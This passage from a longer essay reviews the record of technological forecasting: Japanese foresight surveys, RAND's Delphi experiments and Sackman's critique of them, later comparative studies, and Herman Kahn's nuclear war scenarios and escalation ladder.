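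The usual headline is that about two thirds or 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had come true. That sounds far better than RAND's record. But Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of these realisation rates, gives a more detailed breakdown of how things stood about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
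|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the topics counted as successes were only partly realised. Of the topics in the fifth survey, carried out in 1991, 68 percent were at least partly realised, but only one in ten was fully realised. The share of fully realised topics has fallen with every survey. It isn't clear whether the experts became worse at forecasting, the topics became more ambitious or the assessors became stricter.

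The choice of topics also affects the rate. The assessors considered 530 of the first survey's 644 topics. NISTEP's description suggests that they included every topic forecast to happen before 1991, but included topics forecast for later years only if they had already come true. This selection would raise the rate, which was 64 percent.

More importantly, the assessment of the first five surveys did not compare the forecast year with the year in which the technology appeared, because that year is often hard to pin down. A technology expected in 1985 could arrive in 2005 and still count as realised. The rates therefore show whether the experts chose technologies that eventually proved possible, but not whether their dates were accurate, and dates were the main thing RAND's panels tried to estimate. RAND's results would also look better under a similar standard, since automatic translation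 and the IQ machine would both count as successes.

The differences between fields are probably the most useful part of the record. *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* ("Were the Technologies Listed in Past Forecasting Surveys Realised?", 2010) found high realisation rates in environment, safety, health and the life sciences, and low rates in transport and energy. It also reports that topics the experts expected early were more likely to be realised, and that topics they thought unimportant were less likely to be.

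Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, though cost was also often a reason in energy, infrastructure and space. In communications, another technology had sometimes met the need instead. RAND's results fit this pattern fairly well. Its panels were right about contraception and artificial organs but wrong about fusion and lunar bases, which need huge investments before they are useful. The Japanese experts made some of the same mistakes a generation later. In the fifth survey, they predicted that effective prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a permanently staffed Moon base would arrive between 2011 and 2017.

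Japan's surveys also offer some evidence about how feedback affects forecasts. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared experts' answers before and after they saw the first-round results. The spread of expected dates narrowed by five years on about half the topics, and the expected date moved two or three years later on about a fifth. Later dates would have helped RAND's panels, whose forecasts were usually too early, but most of the events in the Japanese survey are still to come, so the comparison cannot show whether the experts' forecasts improved.

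NISTEP runs the surveys to inform government policy on science and technology. If officials fund the topics that experts consider important and feasible, the forecasts may help bring about the developments they predict, which would make the realisation rate a worse measure of foresight.

### Should forecasts be judged by their usefulness?

Helmer was interested early on in how forecasting shapes society. *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, August 1967) offered forecasts for 2000 mainly to illustrate this effect. Ten years later, after companies such as TRW had imitated the 1964 study and some people had become disappointed with the results, he published a defence of the whole enterprise.

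Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, conceded that predictions more than a few years ahead had often been inaccurate. Forecasters had also missed major events, such as the oil embargo of 1973. But he thought the critics had misunderstood the purpose of forecasting. A good forecast removes avoidable uncertainty, where someone already knows the answer or could work it out, and shows the planner how much uncertainty remains because the information does not exist yet.

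His example was a commercial tree grower, who must choose between producing timber and wood pulp decades before the harvest, and must therefore assume something about future demand for wooden houses and newsprint. Without a forecast, the grower will rely on a private guess. An expert forecast is worth having if it improves even a little on that guess, and one that includes a probability also reminds the grower to prepare for being wrong.

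This is a reasonable argument, and it suggests a fairer way to read some of the 1964 forecasts. Fusion power had only an even chance of arriving by 1986, so an energy planner would have been badly mistaken to count on it instead of continuing to build other power stations. The 90 percent dates would have made this clearer. On average, Gordon and Helmer's respondents placed them 1.8 times as far in the future as their 50 percent dates, which for an event 22 years away means about 40 years.

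Helmer accepted that the usefulness of forecasts depends on their precision and reliability. As evidence of reliability, he cited a survey by Robert Ament at the Institute for the Future, which Helmer had helped to found. According to Helmer, about 60 percent of the events to which earlier Delphi panels had given a 60 percent chance had happened by the time of the survey. That is good calibration, but Ament published in 1970, only six years after the RAND study, so the result covers only the near future, where the panels could rely on existing programmes such as Apollo. It is weak evidence about forecasts for 1984 or 2000, and the panels' picture of 2000 suggests that their calibration was much worse over the longer term.

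Helmer also proposed cross-impact analysis to account for links between events. Experts estimate how each event would change the probability of every other event and enter the estimates in a square table. If the space panel had done this in 1964, a deep cut in the American space budget would have lowered the estimated chances of a lunar base, a flight past Mars and mining on the Moon. Planners would then have seen that these forecasts were likely to succeed or fail together. But the entries are themselves expert guesses, and someone has to think of including the budget cut.

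The natural test of Delphi's usefulness is to compare the decisions of planners who receive a Delphi forecast with those of similar planners who do not. Helmer's paper contains no such comparison. He described a study of transport in California that combined Delphi with cross-impact analysis, and claimed that the approach offered "at least a slightly better chance" of coping with the future, but he did not report whether it had led California's planners to make better decisions.

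## Testing Delphi: RAND's student experiments and Sackman's attack

Dalkey guessed that by 1969 well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned. There was little evidence, however, that questioning a panel several times gave better answers than questioning it once. To test the procedure without waiting until 2000 to check its forecasts, Dalkey and several colleagues tried it on students in the spring and summer of 1968, using questions whose answers the researchers could look up.

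### The case for medians

A group has at least as much relevant information as any one of its members. As Dalkey pointed out, it also has at least as much misinformation, so the quality of the group's answer depends a lot on how one combines the individual answers. For numerical estimates, the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers are.

Suppose five people estimate a number at 2, 5, 10, 30 and 100. The median is 10. If the true number is 10 or more, the answers 2 and 5 are further from it than the median is. If it is less than 10, 30 and 100 are further away. Either way, the median is at least as close to the true number as three of the five answers, counting itself. It usually does better when the true number lies within the range of answers. If the true number is 40, for example, the median is also closer than 100.

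The ordinary average has a similar property:

|average answer − true number| ≤ average of |each answer − true number|

High and low errors partly cancel, so the error of the group's average guess cannot exceed its members' average error. But if everyone guesses too low, no errors cancel and averaging does not help.

Dalkey called the guarantee a near-tautology, and it is weak. It compares the median with the answer of a randomly chosen member, not the best member, and it would hold even for five people who knew nothing about the subject. It also doesn't show that Delphi's later rounds improve the estimate. Each round's median is at least as close to the truth as half of that round's answers, but the last median can still be worse than the first. If the true number in the example is 10 and a persuasive comment moves all five people to 30, the median goes from exactly right to three times the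 true number.

The student data gave a better reason to use groups. Dalkey assembled artificial groups of different sizes from the answers, and the average error of their medians kept falling as the groups grew to 29 members, the largest size he tried. The medians of larger groups also agreed more closely with each other. This agreement matters because a panel's result is of little use if it depends heavily on which experts happened to take part.

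### Questionnaires against discussion

Most of the participants were upper-year and graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whom RAND paid. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Dalkey wanted questions that students could not answer from memory but could reason about, since experts are in a similar position when they forecast.

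The first comparison with face-to-face discussion used ten graduate students who were working at RAND for the summer, split into two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten through four rounds of questionnaires, and the groups swapped methods so that every question was answered both ways. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. If the two methods were equally good, questionnaires would do at least this well about 13 percent of the time, so the result on its own is weak evidence that they are more accurate.

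In a second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. The feedback improved the median on 8 questions and made it worse on 4. The discussion improved it on 9 and made it worse on 8, about what one would expect if talking had no effect.

Dalkey also cited Campbell's 1966 doctoral thesis, in which students made short-term forecasts of 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices, and groups that could talk freely were more accurate on 2. Sackman thought the comparison was unfair in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published. Campbell's discussion groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each index. The indices also tended to move together, so they were not 16 separate tests. In Dalkey's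 own experiment, discussion leaders were chosen at random. Sackman also cited a 1970 study by Farquhar in which face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi groups at estimating the work needed for complex software.

These objections seem right. A committee whose members know different parts of a problem, led by an experienced chair, might do much better than five students discussing telephones. Dalkey's more cautious conclusion, that discussion had shown no advantage over taking the median, holds up better than his view that discussion usually makes estimates worse.

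### The gain from a second round

Delphi's distinctive claim is that feedback improves a panel's answers. The table shows how group medians changed between the first and second rounds. The first three rows come from Dalkey, and the last from Dalkey and Brown's *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971).

| What people received before answering again | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
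|---|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles, almanac questions | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Nothing, after 24 hours | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Nothing, after half an hour | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Median and quartiles, predictions | 45 | 69 | 14 |

On almanac questions, 64 percent of the medians that changed became more accurate. None of the eleven groups behind these figures had more losses than gains, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reconsidering answers without feedback did not help. But when the two groups that had received no feedback later saw the medians and quartiles, only one improved. The other had six gains and six losses, though Dalkey wrote that both had improved.

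The size of the gain matters as well as its frequency. RAND measured a group's error as the natural logarithm of the ratio between its median and the true answer, ignoring the sign. An error of 0 means the median was exactly right, and 0.69 means it was twice or half the true number. In the comparison groups for which Dalkey and Brown reported averages, a second round reduced the error by 4 or 5 percent. In one set it fell from 1.04 to 1.00, so a typical median that had been wrong by a factor of 2.8 was now wrong by a factor of 2.7. That gain may justify a quick, cheap second questionnaire, but it would hardly justify months of extra work by busy experts.

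### Agreement and error

Dalkey next asked whether groups that agreed more were also more accurate. For single questions the connection was weak, with a correlation of 0.26 between the spread of the answers and the error of the median. But when he averaged over many questions with a similar spread, the error was nearly proportional to the spread.

The line was steeper than it would have been if the students' answers had only scattered around the truth. Scatter alone would typically have put the median of 14 answers off by about a quarter of their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The actual errors were appreciably larger, and they stayed in the same proportion to the spread. Dalkey called this proportion the bias. It is the shared error that the bombing panel could not have detected, but the researchers could measure it here because they had the true answers.

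A rough calculation from Dalkey and Brown's figures shows the size of the error the students shared. Their groups had about 19 members, and the standard deviation of the logarithms of their answers averaged 1.4. Random scatter alone would make a group's median wrong by a factor of about 1.4, but the typical median was wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Most of that error came from mistakes the students had in common, and recruiting more students of the same kind would not remove those.

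Feedback brought the answers much closer together without making them much more accurate, so Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. Dalkey and Brown found the same for predictions, where the ratio of error to spread fell on only 3 of the 32 questions and typically rose by a factor of 1.8 on the others. The first round's range is therefore a better guide to how much a panel knows than the last round's, even if the later rounds slightly improve the median.

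Students who rated their own knowledge most highly were no more accurate than the whole group. But the group's answers tended to have smaller errors on questions where its average self-rating was high. Organisers can therefore use these ratings to judge which of a panel's answers to trust.

### Why people changed their answers

The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the larger the change tended to be. Dalkey described two forces, a strong pull towards the median and a weaker one towards the true answer. The second is harder to explain, since nobody had told the students the true answers. Dalkey thought feedback might lead people to use knowledge they had not used in the first round.

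A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true number is 100, and three people say 90 while three others say 30. The average is 60. If the three who said 30 move up to that average and the others stay at 90, the new average is 75, even though nobody has learned anything about the subject.

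The process depends on the stubborn people being right. If the true number in the same example is 30, the average still moves from 60 to 75, further from the truth. People often hold firm on almanac questions because they know something, but on a question about the distant future they may hold firm because they have argued for a technology all their careers. The student experiments cannot show whether stubbornness on such questions is a sign of accuracy.

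Dalkey also tested whether sharing reasons made answers more accurate. In one experiment, students whose second-round answers fell outside the first round's interquartile range gave their reasons, and the organisers sent the group a summary before the third round. A comparison group saw only the statistics. Sharing reasons did not increase accuracy. In an earlier experiment that also used reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards.

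This is awkward for Delphi, because the exchange of reasons is supposed to distinguish it from an opinion poll. But the students had only general knowledge to exchange, and Dalkey warned that solid information might have a different effect. In 1969 some groups received an additional fact before their second answer, and Dalkey and Brown reported that their average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81. This means the typical median was wrong by a factor of 3.6 before the fact and 2.2 after it. Comparison groups received no such fact, and their error fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. Organisers who want a better second round should therefore probably put their effort into finding data. The 1951 bombing study, which gave its experts data they had asked for, may have been better designed in this respect than many of its successors.

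### From almanacs to forecasts

To find out whether these results carried over to forecasts, Dalkey and Brown asked 151 UCLA students in May 1969 about events one to six months away. The questions included how many minutes the first American astronaut to leave the lunar module would spend on the Moon's surface and how many votes Georges Pompidou would receive in the French presidential election.

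Feedback worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions. Of the medians that changed, 76 percent improved. The spread of the first answers also correlated more strongly with the error, at 0.63 compared with 0.39 for almanac questions. The counts in the table somewhat exaggerate the evidence, because the 128 results come from only 32 questions, each answered by four groups.

RAND had written 40 questions but could not score eight of them, either because the answers were too complicated to obtain or because the wording left no meaningful answer. At least one of the scored answers also looks wrong. The questionnaire asked how many homes Americans would begin building in July, and the recorded answer, 1,356,000, is close to the total for all of 1969 and is probably an annual rate. Using a monthly figure would remove most of the students' apparent error on this question, which was the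 largest in the study, but would change the overall average only slightly.

The students could start from last year's traffic deaths or the last election's results, but RAND's 1964 panels had no such figures for fusion power or lunar bases.

#### Forecasts as probabilities

Thomas Brown, another RAND researcher, wanted experts to state probabilities, which others could combine and use in models of decisions. His *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems* (1970) discussed how to reward people for doing this well. The reward has to be set so that people expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. One rule that does this gives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, where *p* is the stated probability. Someone who believes there is a 70 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they report certainty.

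In July 1970, 31 UCLA students gave probability forecasts of economic, political and military quantities for that December. *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Brown, 1973) reported that nearly all of them managed the task. But they were overconfident, as the true answers tended to fall in the tails of their distributions, among the values they had considered unlikely. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a research review, described overconfidence in most of the tasks people had studied.

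Combining the forecasts helped, and the best method Brown tried used the students' whole probability distributions. This would reduce overconfidence because it keeps disagreement in the forecast, whereas Delphi's feedback tends to remove it. If one person is certain that a figure will lie between 10 and 20 and another that it will lie between 40 and 50, their averaged forecast gives each range a 50 percent chance.

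Only four of the 31 students did better than the combined forecast. They were studying history, economics, counsellor education and opera, and it is hard to see how anyone could have picked them in advance. A single set of questions also can't show whether they were skilled or lucky.

### Sackman's attack

Harold Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies for the Air Force and recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until someone had established it scientifically. He judged the studies by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires, which most of them failed badly.

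Sackman first criticised the choice of experts. Organisers often recruited people they knew, seldom reported their qualifications and did not explain dropouts. A 1973 New Yorker article had described one example, in which the consultancy Arthur D. Little was using Delphi to help the US government set a safe level of exposure to asbestos. According to the article, every member of the health panel except the physician Irving Selikoff had been a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or had received its support for research. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the effects of asbestos when studies of workers' deaths had already shown them.

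Sackman also doubted that expertise made much difference. When he asked his graduate students to put RAND's 1964 forecasts about automation and science in order of date, their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the experts'. He admitted that this was an informal classroom exercise, and the students answered up to several years after the panel. It also measured agreement with the experts, not accuracy. Earlier research by Kaplan and colleagues is more relevant because it measured accuracy. The better-informed half of their participants got 56 percent of short-term predictions right and the other half 50 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

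Sackman also complained that the questions were vague. If a panel is asked when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace, someone who thinks of printed books could name the sixteenth century, and someone who thinks of computers in every home around the world might choose a date after 2000. He compared such questions to inkblots, because the answers depend on what each person sees in them. He thought people also answered too fast. When he took part in a Delphi study, he got through 207 items in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and had no confidence in his answers.

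Sackman's most lasting criticism was that Delphi pushes panellists towards the median. He compared it to a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move. People who judge alone how far it moves give very different distances, but when they hear one another's estimates they soon settle on a common figure, though the light has not moved. Sackman concluded that Delphi's consensus was "specious".

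The light experiment shows that people can converge even when they have no knowledge to share. It does not show that convergence in Delphi is always uninformative, since RAND's students became slightly more accurate as they converged. Dalkey's data support a milder version of the charge, because answers moved mostly towards the median and only a little towards the truth.

Finally, Sackman objected that Delphi researchers almost never measured reliability, for example by putting the same questions to a second panel. He was right about most applied studies but unfair to Dalkey, who had compared the medians of different groups. Sackman dismissed another of Dalkey's reliability figures because he thought it came from answers given after feedback, but Dalkey had said it came from the first round.

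Sackman also misread one of the few comparisons between panels. Two groups of experts had independently forecast dates for the same 55 items. For events expected before 1990, the differences between their medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Sackman took this to mean that one panel's median could be off by 7 years either way. But both panels contribute to the difference, so if they vary equally, each has a standard deviation of about 2.5 years and a margin of about 5 years. That is fairly good agreement for events up to 20 years away.

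### What Delphi's defenders replied

Sackman set out several of the defenders' answers in order to argue against them. One was that Delphi is not a psychological test, so standards for tests do not apply. This is partly right. A pollster needs a representative sample to learn what a population thinks, but the organisers of a Delphi study want to know what will happen, so they should choose people who know the subject, even if they are untypical. They should still say whom they chose and write clear questions.

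Defenders also said that a tool, once developed, does not need a new experiment for each use. Sackman accepted this for a voltmeter but not for a questionnaire, whose results depend on the wording and on who answers. Defenders pointed to Delphi's successes with almanac questions and short-range predictions. Sackman replied that these did not carry over to complex events decades away, and the record of the 1964 forecasts suggests that he was right.

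Nanus, Wooten and Borko, who used Delphi to study the social effects of multinational computer systems, made a smaller claim for the method. They called their results closer to structured brainstorming than to scientific prediction. Sackman had little objection to Delphi as an informal exercise. But defending Delphi on these grounds works only if the organisers do not publish medians and quartiles as forecasts.

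A better reply to his recommendation is that he never compared Delphi with the alternatives. He acknowledged that his report left out scenarios, trend lines, games and other methods. Planners who dropped Delphi would probably have turned to a committee or a single adviser. The rigorous questionnaires that Sackman preferred would have measured experts' opinions more precisely, but they could not have given the experts knowledge that nobody had. He also conceded that he had only suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. His criticisms are good reasons for organisers to run panels differently and for readers to distrust a consensus, but they don't show that another method would have done better.

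### Later experiments

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed controlled studies of Delphi. In twelve studies, Delphi was more accurate than statistical groups, in which researchers combine separate answers. It was less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

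Twelve to two is a strong score, and it supports Dalkey's finding that feedback usually helps, but a count of wins does not show how large they were. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea, which makes its results hard to generalise. The editors' *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* added that validation studies were few and often left out relevant conditions.

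Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, counted again the studies comparing Delphi with discussion groups. They excluded two that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced Delphi's lead to three studies against one. They then ran their own experiment, dividing 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania into 44 groups. Eleven groups used each of the four methods in the title to answer ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000.

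The Delphi groups answered twice, and between rounds they saw one another's estimates and comments. The nominal groups wrote down estimates, discussed them and then estimated again in private. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts whose final value depended on the correct answer. Delphi had the lowest average error, at 5.6 percentage points, followed by nominal groups at 5.9, markets at 7.1 and ordinary meetings at 7.2, but the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant.

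Delphi was also the only method that did significantly better than averaging the students' initial estimates. Part of that advantage may have come from comparing the median of the final Delphi answers with the mean of the initial ones, since a median is less sensitive to extreme guesses. Graefe and Armstrong could have isolated the effect of feedback better by comparing the two medians. But the nominal groups had the same possible advantage from using the median, and they did not significantly beat the initial average.

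The students had more confidence in Delphi's answers than in those of any other method, but they preferred the methods that let them talk. A manager who wants people to accept a forecast might therefore choose a discussion with private estimates before and after, apparently with little loss of accuracy. Earlier comparisons do not rule this out, since one found nominal groups more accurate than Delphi and two found no difference.

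The students in this experiment had much the same general knowledge, so they had little to teach one another. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do better where each member knows something the others do not, and where junior members might hesitate to contradict a boss. Their prediction is plausible, and many real panels meet these conditions, but the experiment did not test it.

Wright and Rowe concluded in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* (2011) that, for forecasts reaching decades ahead, researchers also need ways to compare methods without relying on outcomes. Until the outcomes are known, researchers can at least check whether the questions were clear, whether the panel covered the relevant fields and whether the organisers passed on the dissenters' reasons, although a panel that does all this well can still give the wrong date.

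## Herman Kahn's scenarios of nuclear war

Delphi's organisers asked experts when things would happen. Herman Kahn, a physicist who joined RAND in 1947, thought nuclear planners had not even imagined most of the ways a war could start, spread or stop. To find more of them, he worked through hypothetical wars one step at a time. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of passages from Kahn's books.

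### From computers and war games to stories

RAND's early studies often used systems analysis, which compared thousands of possible weapon systems under simplified conditions and picked the best one. Kahn was good at the computing this required. His speciality was the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a probability by running a random process many times. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) quotes his example of solitaire. Going through every possible order of the cards would take too long, but a player can estimate the chance of winning by playing a thousand games and counting the wins.

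In the mid-1950s Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose 100 bombers set out and each independently has a 60 percent chance of reaching its target. A Monte Carlo calculation will show that about 60 get through, usually between 50 and 70. Kahn and Mann called this variation statistical uncertainty. Repeating the calculation cannot show whether the enemy will attack at all, or how a government would weigh its own civilians' lives against those of an ally. They called this "real uncertainty", and warned analysts against becoming so fond of their models that they neglected it. According to Fosbrook, Kahn later came to see scenarios as one of the best ways of dealing with real uncertainty.

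The scenario took its form from war games. OpAnalytics explains that, since the early nineteenth century, Prussian-style games had opened with a "general situation", which told both players what each would know in a real war, and a secret "special situation" for each side. Early American games about nuclear war needed much less background. In the talk *Political-Military Scenarios*, RAND researcher DeWeerd (1967) recalled openings with little more than the fact that one side had launched a surprise atomic attack on the other at a given time. American nuclear superiority was so great that the politics hardly seemed to matter.

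Once the Soviet Union could do serious damage in return, planners had to consider limited wars. The opening scenario of a game about such a war has to explain its limits. Players need to know what each country wants, how much it would sacrifice for it and on what terms it would stop fighting. DeWeerd remembered a game with no opening scenario, in which the player representing Britain responded to a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado.

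### Where the word came from

The usual story is that the word "scenario" came from Hollywood. Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) credits Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for RAND. Rosten supposedly took a slightly old-fashioned term for the outline of a proposed film and applied it to his colleagues' imagined futures. The film industry had taken the word from Italian theatre, where it meant stage scenery.

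The story may be true of RAND, but Rosten was not the first to use the word in military circles. In the summer of 1944, two years before Project RAND began, DeWeerd was a major at the headquarters of the Army Ground Forces and heard Lieutenant General Ben Lear ask for the "scenario" of a recent military event. DeWeerd knew the word only from radio and film scripts and thought the general was joking. This account relies on DeWeerd's memory more than twenty years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

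His reaction supports the link with film, since film was where an American officer in 1944 expected to meet the word. But Lear wanted an account of something that had already happened, so Rosten could still have been the first to apply the word to imagined wars. The word spread slowly. DeWeerd found no entry for it in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's dictionary of military terms in 1964, and a Naval War College report of 1966 described it as just starting to replace "general situation".

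### Climbing the escalation ladder

Kahn's best-known scenario is the "escalation ladder" in *On Escalation* (1965), which has 44 rungs leading from an ordinary quarrel to all-out nuclear war. The ladder has no named leaders and no date. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes a description that calls it "a generalized (or abstract) scenario" because an analyst can fit a particular crisis to it.

Kahn began with two opponents in what he called a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win by increasing its efforts if the other did not respond. Each side therefore holds back more from fear that the other will match the next step or overreact than because of the step's own drawbacks.

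A July 1965 review in The New York Review of Books described the ladder from the bottom up. The lowest rungs are incidents such as the 1964 naval clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which terrified much of the world, reached only rung 9, "Dramatic Military Confrontation". On the rungs above it, the two sides break off diplomatic relations, fight on land and issue nuclear ultimatums, and at rung 17 they start to evacuate cities. From rung 21 they use nuclear weapons, sparingly at first and then in increasing numbers. Rung 44 is "Spasm or Insensate War", in which both sides fire everything.

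At each rung of his escalation ladder, Kahn varied whether each side climbed, waited or backed down. He also varied the kind of nuclear war. According to Shuttleworth's *Closed System*, a review in *New Left Review*, people had talked as if a spasm war were the only possibility. Kahn added a war in which the two sides take turns destroying one city at a time until one of them calls a halt, and a war in which they attack only each other's forces, with or without trying to spare civilians. He argued that if the exchange of cities stopped early, it would kill fewer people than the Second World War.

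Kahn concluded that many paths lead from a minor crisis to all-out war and that none of them is inevitable. He thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was the clearest one available to both sides, and that two or three uses would wear it away. He considered uncontrolled escalation more likely after a second or third use than after the first. He therefore thought the United States would be very short-sighted to cross the line for military convenience.

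These conclusions depend heavily on Kahn's assumption that nations would probably not slide automatically into a larger war after a nuclear exchange, particularly if they had reliable command systems and understood the tactics of controlled response. But nuclear explosions might destroy the command systems, and a government that has just lost a city may not believe that the enemy intends to stop. The ladder describes intermediate steps but gives no evidence about how often leaders would manage to stop at one, and nobody has fought a nuclear war on any of the upper rungs.

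Kahn admitted that no one knew the probability of things going wrong, but he warned that the chance of an eventual war might be very high if governments kept playing "chicken", the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Even a small risk adds up over repeated crises. If each crisis has a 2 percent chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is about 33 percent. Each success may also make leaders bolder because, as Kahn noted, the danger starts to look less real than the prizes.

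### Why Kahn wrote scenarios

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation outside New York, to study what he called "important issues, not just urgent ones", according to Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*. His co-founders were the defence analyst Max Singer and the mathematician Donald Brennan, and federal contracts and company donations funded the work. Kahn (1963) gave his fullest account of what scenarios were for in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, a report for an early client, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency.

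Kahn began with evidence that planners had neglected important cases. He, Helmer and others had polled American analysts, more or less formally, about the most likely ways for a nuclear war to start. Most ranked three possibilities highest, all beginning in a very tense crisis: an unintended war, a deliberate Soviet strike and a deliberate American strike. An unintended war in normal times ranked fourth, and a deliberate Soviet strike in normal times ranked fifth. Yet Kahn estimated that in the 1950s about 90 percent of professional attention had gone to the fifth possibility and the other 10 percent to the fourth.

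Kahn's complaint is valid, although planners can have good reasons to study an unlikely attack, as Brown argued in defence of work on exactly this case. A war that grew out of a crisis could be just as destructive, and the analysts themselves thought it more likely. Kahn gave scenarios and war games some of the credit for a later shift of attention towards crises. They may deserve it, but the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis of 1962 would have shifted the attention even of planners who had never read a scenario.

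Kahn also valued scenarios for their effect on how analysts think. Analysts who keep to abstractions can avoid awkward details, because no one set of details seems more worth studying than another. Writing even a few arbitrary cases forces them to decide, for instance, who gives an order and what the other side knows then. A story can also combine military, political and psychological factors, including a particular leader's personality. It discourages what Kahn called "carry-over" thinking, the habit of treating 1965 as if it were 1945. Analysts could use the same technique on real crises, such as Suez or Berlin, by asking how else they might have ended.

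Kahn's most questionable reason for using scenarios was that they could serve as artificial "case histories", partly making up for the shortage of real ones. Real cases are valuable because they can surprise the person studying them. An invented case contains only what its writer already thought possible, so it can reveal the writer's beliefs but cannot show that they are wrong. War games do a little better, because an opponent may make an unexpected move. But Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union in such a game mostly reflects the players' own understanding of Soviet behaviour.

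### Invented detail and the author's judgment

In the 1963 report, Kahn answered two criticisms of scenarios, which he labelled "paranoid" and "schizophrenic". The first was that only an unreasonably suspicious person could dream up such plots. Kahn answered that analysts have to consider any unpleasant way others might find to destroy their country. The second, which he took more seriously, was that scenarios could be so far removed from reality that they misled people. He replied that critics could hardly be sure a scenario had lost touch with a reality that did not exist yet, and that if a particular scenario was unrealistic, the fault lay in that scenario and not in the method.

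This second reply is too lenient on the method. A method for studying the future should give its users a way to tell a good scenario from a bad one, but Kahn conceded that plausibility was hard to establish. One could usually only ask whether features of the present might reasonably continue. He also admitted that a scenario written by one person does little about its author's bias except make it easier to see.

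Kahn's own books show how invented detail can be mistaken for knowledge. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes his plan for feeding survivors after a nuclear war. Officials would label food according to how radioactive it was and give the more contaminated food to old people, who would probably die of something else before the radiation gave them cancer. The reasoning about cancer is sound, but the plan also requires working instruments, honest labels, enough officials to inspect the food, and hungry people who obey them. The precision of the medical argument makes it easy to overlook these assumptions, which are much more doubtful.

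Kahn knew that numbers could give a false impression of certainty. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, he defended using them as the only way to communicate even intuitions accurately, and said he had taken care to add words such as "might" and "about". In later experiments, people judged a story more probable when it included extra detail, so there is some reason to doubt that such words are enough.

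DeWeerd's defence of detail was weaker. He argued that one mistake ruins a prediction of a single event, but that the credible parts of a well-developed scenario make up for a weak one. That may be true of the setting for a game, where players can accept one odd premise and carry on. It is false of a forecast in which each event depends on the one before, because an error about one event undermines the forecast of every later one.

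He made a better argument against dismissing scenarios because they seem incredible. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a famous general, wrote the opening for a war game in which Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor by surprise. His fellow officers called it too improbable to base an exercise on, and Japan made the attack the following year. DeWeerd thought people would also have rejected nearly all of America's important crises since 1958 if someone had described them in advance. These cases show that seeming incredible is a poor reason to discard a scenario, but we can't infer from them that incredible scenarios often come true, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that didn't.

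The client's judgment could distort scenarios as much as the author's. DeWeerd warned that people sometimes wrote scenarios expressly to make a particular weapon look good, and he advised writers of contingency plans that their work would be acceptable only if they saw the world as senior decision-makers did. Six years later, in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) wrote that the main deficiency of defence scenarios was that their authors usually wrote them for a crisis or war the client had chosen. This undermines Kahn's main purpose, because clients are unlikely to choose a war they have overlooked.

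### Does rehearsing a war make it seem manageable?

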